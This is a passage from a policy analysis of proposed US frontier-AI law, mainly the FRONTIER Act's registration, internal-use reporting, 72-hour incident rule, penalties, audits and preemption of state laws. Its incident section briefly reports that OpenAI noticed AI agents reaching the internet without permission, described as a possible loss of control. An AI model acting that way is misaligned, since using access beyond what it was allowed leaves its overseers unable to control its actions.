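Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. The bill on frontier models, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive reports from developers.

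The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to register before developing or operating a frontier model, but the registration form covers the company's offices, owners and contacts, not its models. The Act would not bring back the notices of planned training runs that BIS proposed in 2024.

The bill's rules on internal use mostly copy the states' rules and improve on them in places. Large developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of "an assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless the Under Secretary agreed to another schedule. The states ask for a summary of "any assessment", so a company could more easily claim under state law than under the federal bill that it had nothing to summarise. Unlike Cal OES, the Under Secretary would have to review each summary.

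The test for a large developer is different too. Over the previous three years, the company and its affiliates must have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory that earned $60 million and spent $2 billion would be covered, even though its revenue is far below the states' $500 million threshold, while one with no revenue would still be exempt.

The incident rule is a bigger improvement. A developer would have to report loss of control of a frontier model even if nobody was hurt, within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack by 23 July 2026. It might have had to report in late May, when it first noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

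The maximum penalty is $1 million a day for each violation. A company that filed a summary 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. The bill also penalises false statements in transparency reports and registration forms. Lying to a federal agency in a confidential summary would usually be a crime under existing law.

Developers that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years would also have to hire a licensed *independent verification organisation*. It would assess how well the company controlled catastrophic risks, expressly including those from internal use, and report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. The company would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. This would do much to solve the problem that officials can't check what companies tell them.

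The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model's internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order could apply to particular people or purposes. No other provision in these laws and bills deals so directly with who is using a model and why. But the Secretary would first have to find this out, and the quarterly summary doesn't have to include it. An executive's lobbying campaign wouldn't qualify as a catastrophic risk anyway, because the bill defines the term almost exactly as the states do.

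In return, states would lose much of their power over the subject. Section 9 would stop them from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). A state or company could argue that the word "new" leaves existing laws alone, but the summary says the section targets statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

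For internal deployment, the main loss would be DIGIT's power to add questions. The Under Secretary could set the format of the federal reports, which might allow similar questions, but one office would then decide for the whole country. Reporting could also lapse for six months if the state duties ended as soon as the bill became law, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the channel for internal-use summaries.

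Trahan changed her position on preemption after the midterm elections. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits concerning recursive self-improvement. Those disclosures could reveal a lot about how companies use their models to build new ones. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes.

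| Proposal | Notice of training runs | Internal deployment | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Great American AI Act (June draft)** | None among its main duties | Published framework covers internal-use risk | Blocks state laws on building models for three years |
| **FRONTIER Act (July)** | No; companies register, but not individual runs | Quarterly summary; independent assessment at the largest developers | Displaces state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incidents |
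| **FRONTIER Act (November revision)** | Not known | Adds disclosures on recursive self-improvement | More protective state laws survive |

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted on 29 November that Trahan hadn't released the full text of the revision. A federal floor would be hard to apply without that text. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is weaker than the federal 72-hour deadline, but its whistleblower protections might be stronger than anything in the final bill, so someone would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single provisions.

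Neither chamber appears to have passed the FRONTIER Act as of early December, and it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass a new version in the House without Republican votes, but they would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate and, if Trump vetoed the bill, two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

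### When a federal incident report replaces a state one

California and New York let a developer satisfy the state's duty to report critical safety incidents by following federal rules instead, if the state agency has designated those rules. The agency can designate federal rules that are at least as strict as the state's, or substantially equivalent. In New York, according to Cooley, the developer must also send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time.

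Either a federal statute or federal guidance can qualify, so a state could designate a federal standard without waiting for Congress. The two states' clauses cover only incident reports, so a company using the federal route for incidents would still have to send its internal-use summary to Cal OES and DIGIT. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, is much broader and would also displace the states' transparency rules.

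### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

The accord is voluntary and isn't law, so it can't preempt state law. None of its reported commitments requires a company to send the government regular information about internal use. A reporting law, by contrast, sets a deadline, names the agency that receives the report and lets the state seek a penalty.

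A company board committee independent of the chief executive could ask who was using an unreleased model and for what, and an auditor could check the answer. Both could look beyond catastrophic risk unless the company chose to limit them. A company that agreed to these checks would have little basis for a First Amendment complaint. But a chief executive who wanted to hide something would have a say in how the company carried them out.

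### What each side wants

OpenAI has consistently preferred a single national system. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European ones, arguing that duplicate rules would slow innovation and burden smaller developers. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53 a few weeks earlier, so it isn't simply trying to avoid regulation through a federal law.

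Anthropic also prefers federal rules but has been more willing to accept state ones in the meantime. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said AI development would continue even without agreement in Washington. It also argued that a legal duty would stop developers from cutting back on safety disclosures as competition increased.

The Trump administration argues that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies down. In its March framework, it asked Congress to preempt state laws on developers' liability and not to create a new federal rulemaking body, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act may conflict with the second request because its Under Secretary would write rules. However, Bullock describes a remarkable shift in the administration's statements on AI risk after Anthropic announced Mythos in April.

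The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier reporting than for AI law in general. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, warned at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But the internal-use duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and all three states ask for almost the same summary. The argument would be stronger if DIGIT and other state agencies each added their own questions.

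Many state legislators in both parties want to keep their powers. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court against other state laws. One signatory was Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286. He told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that states can test different approaches for Congress to learn from. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he still plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.
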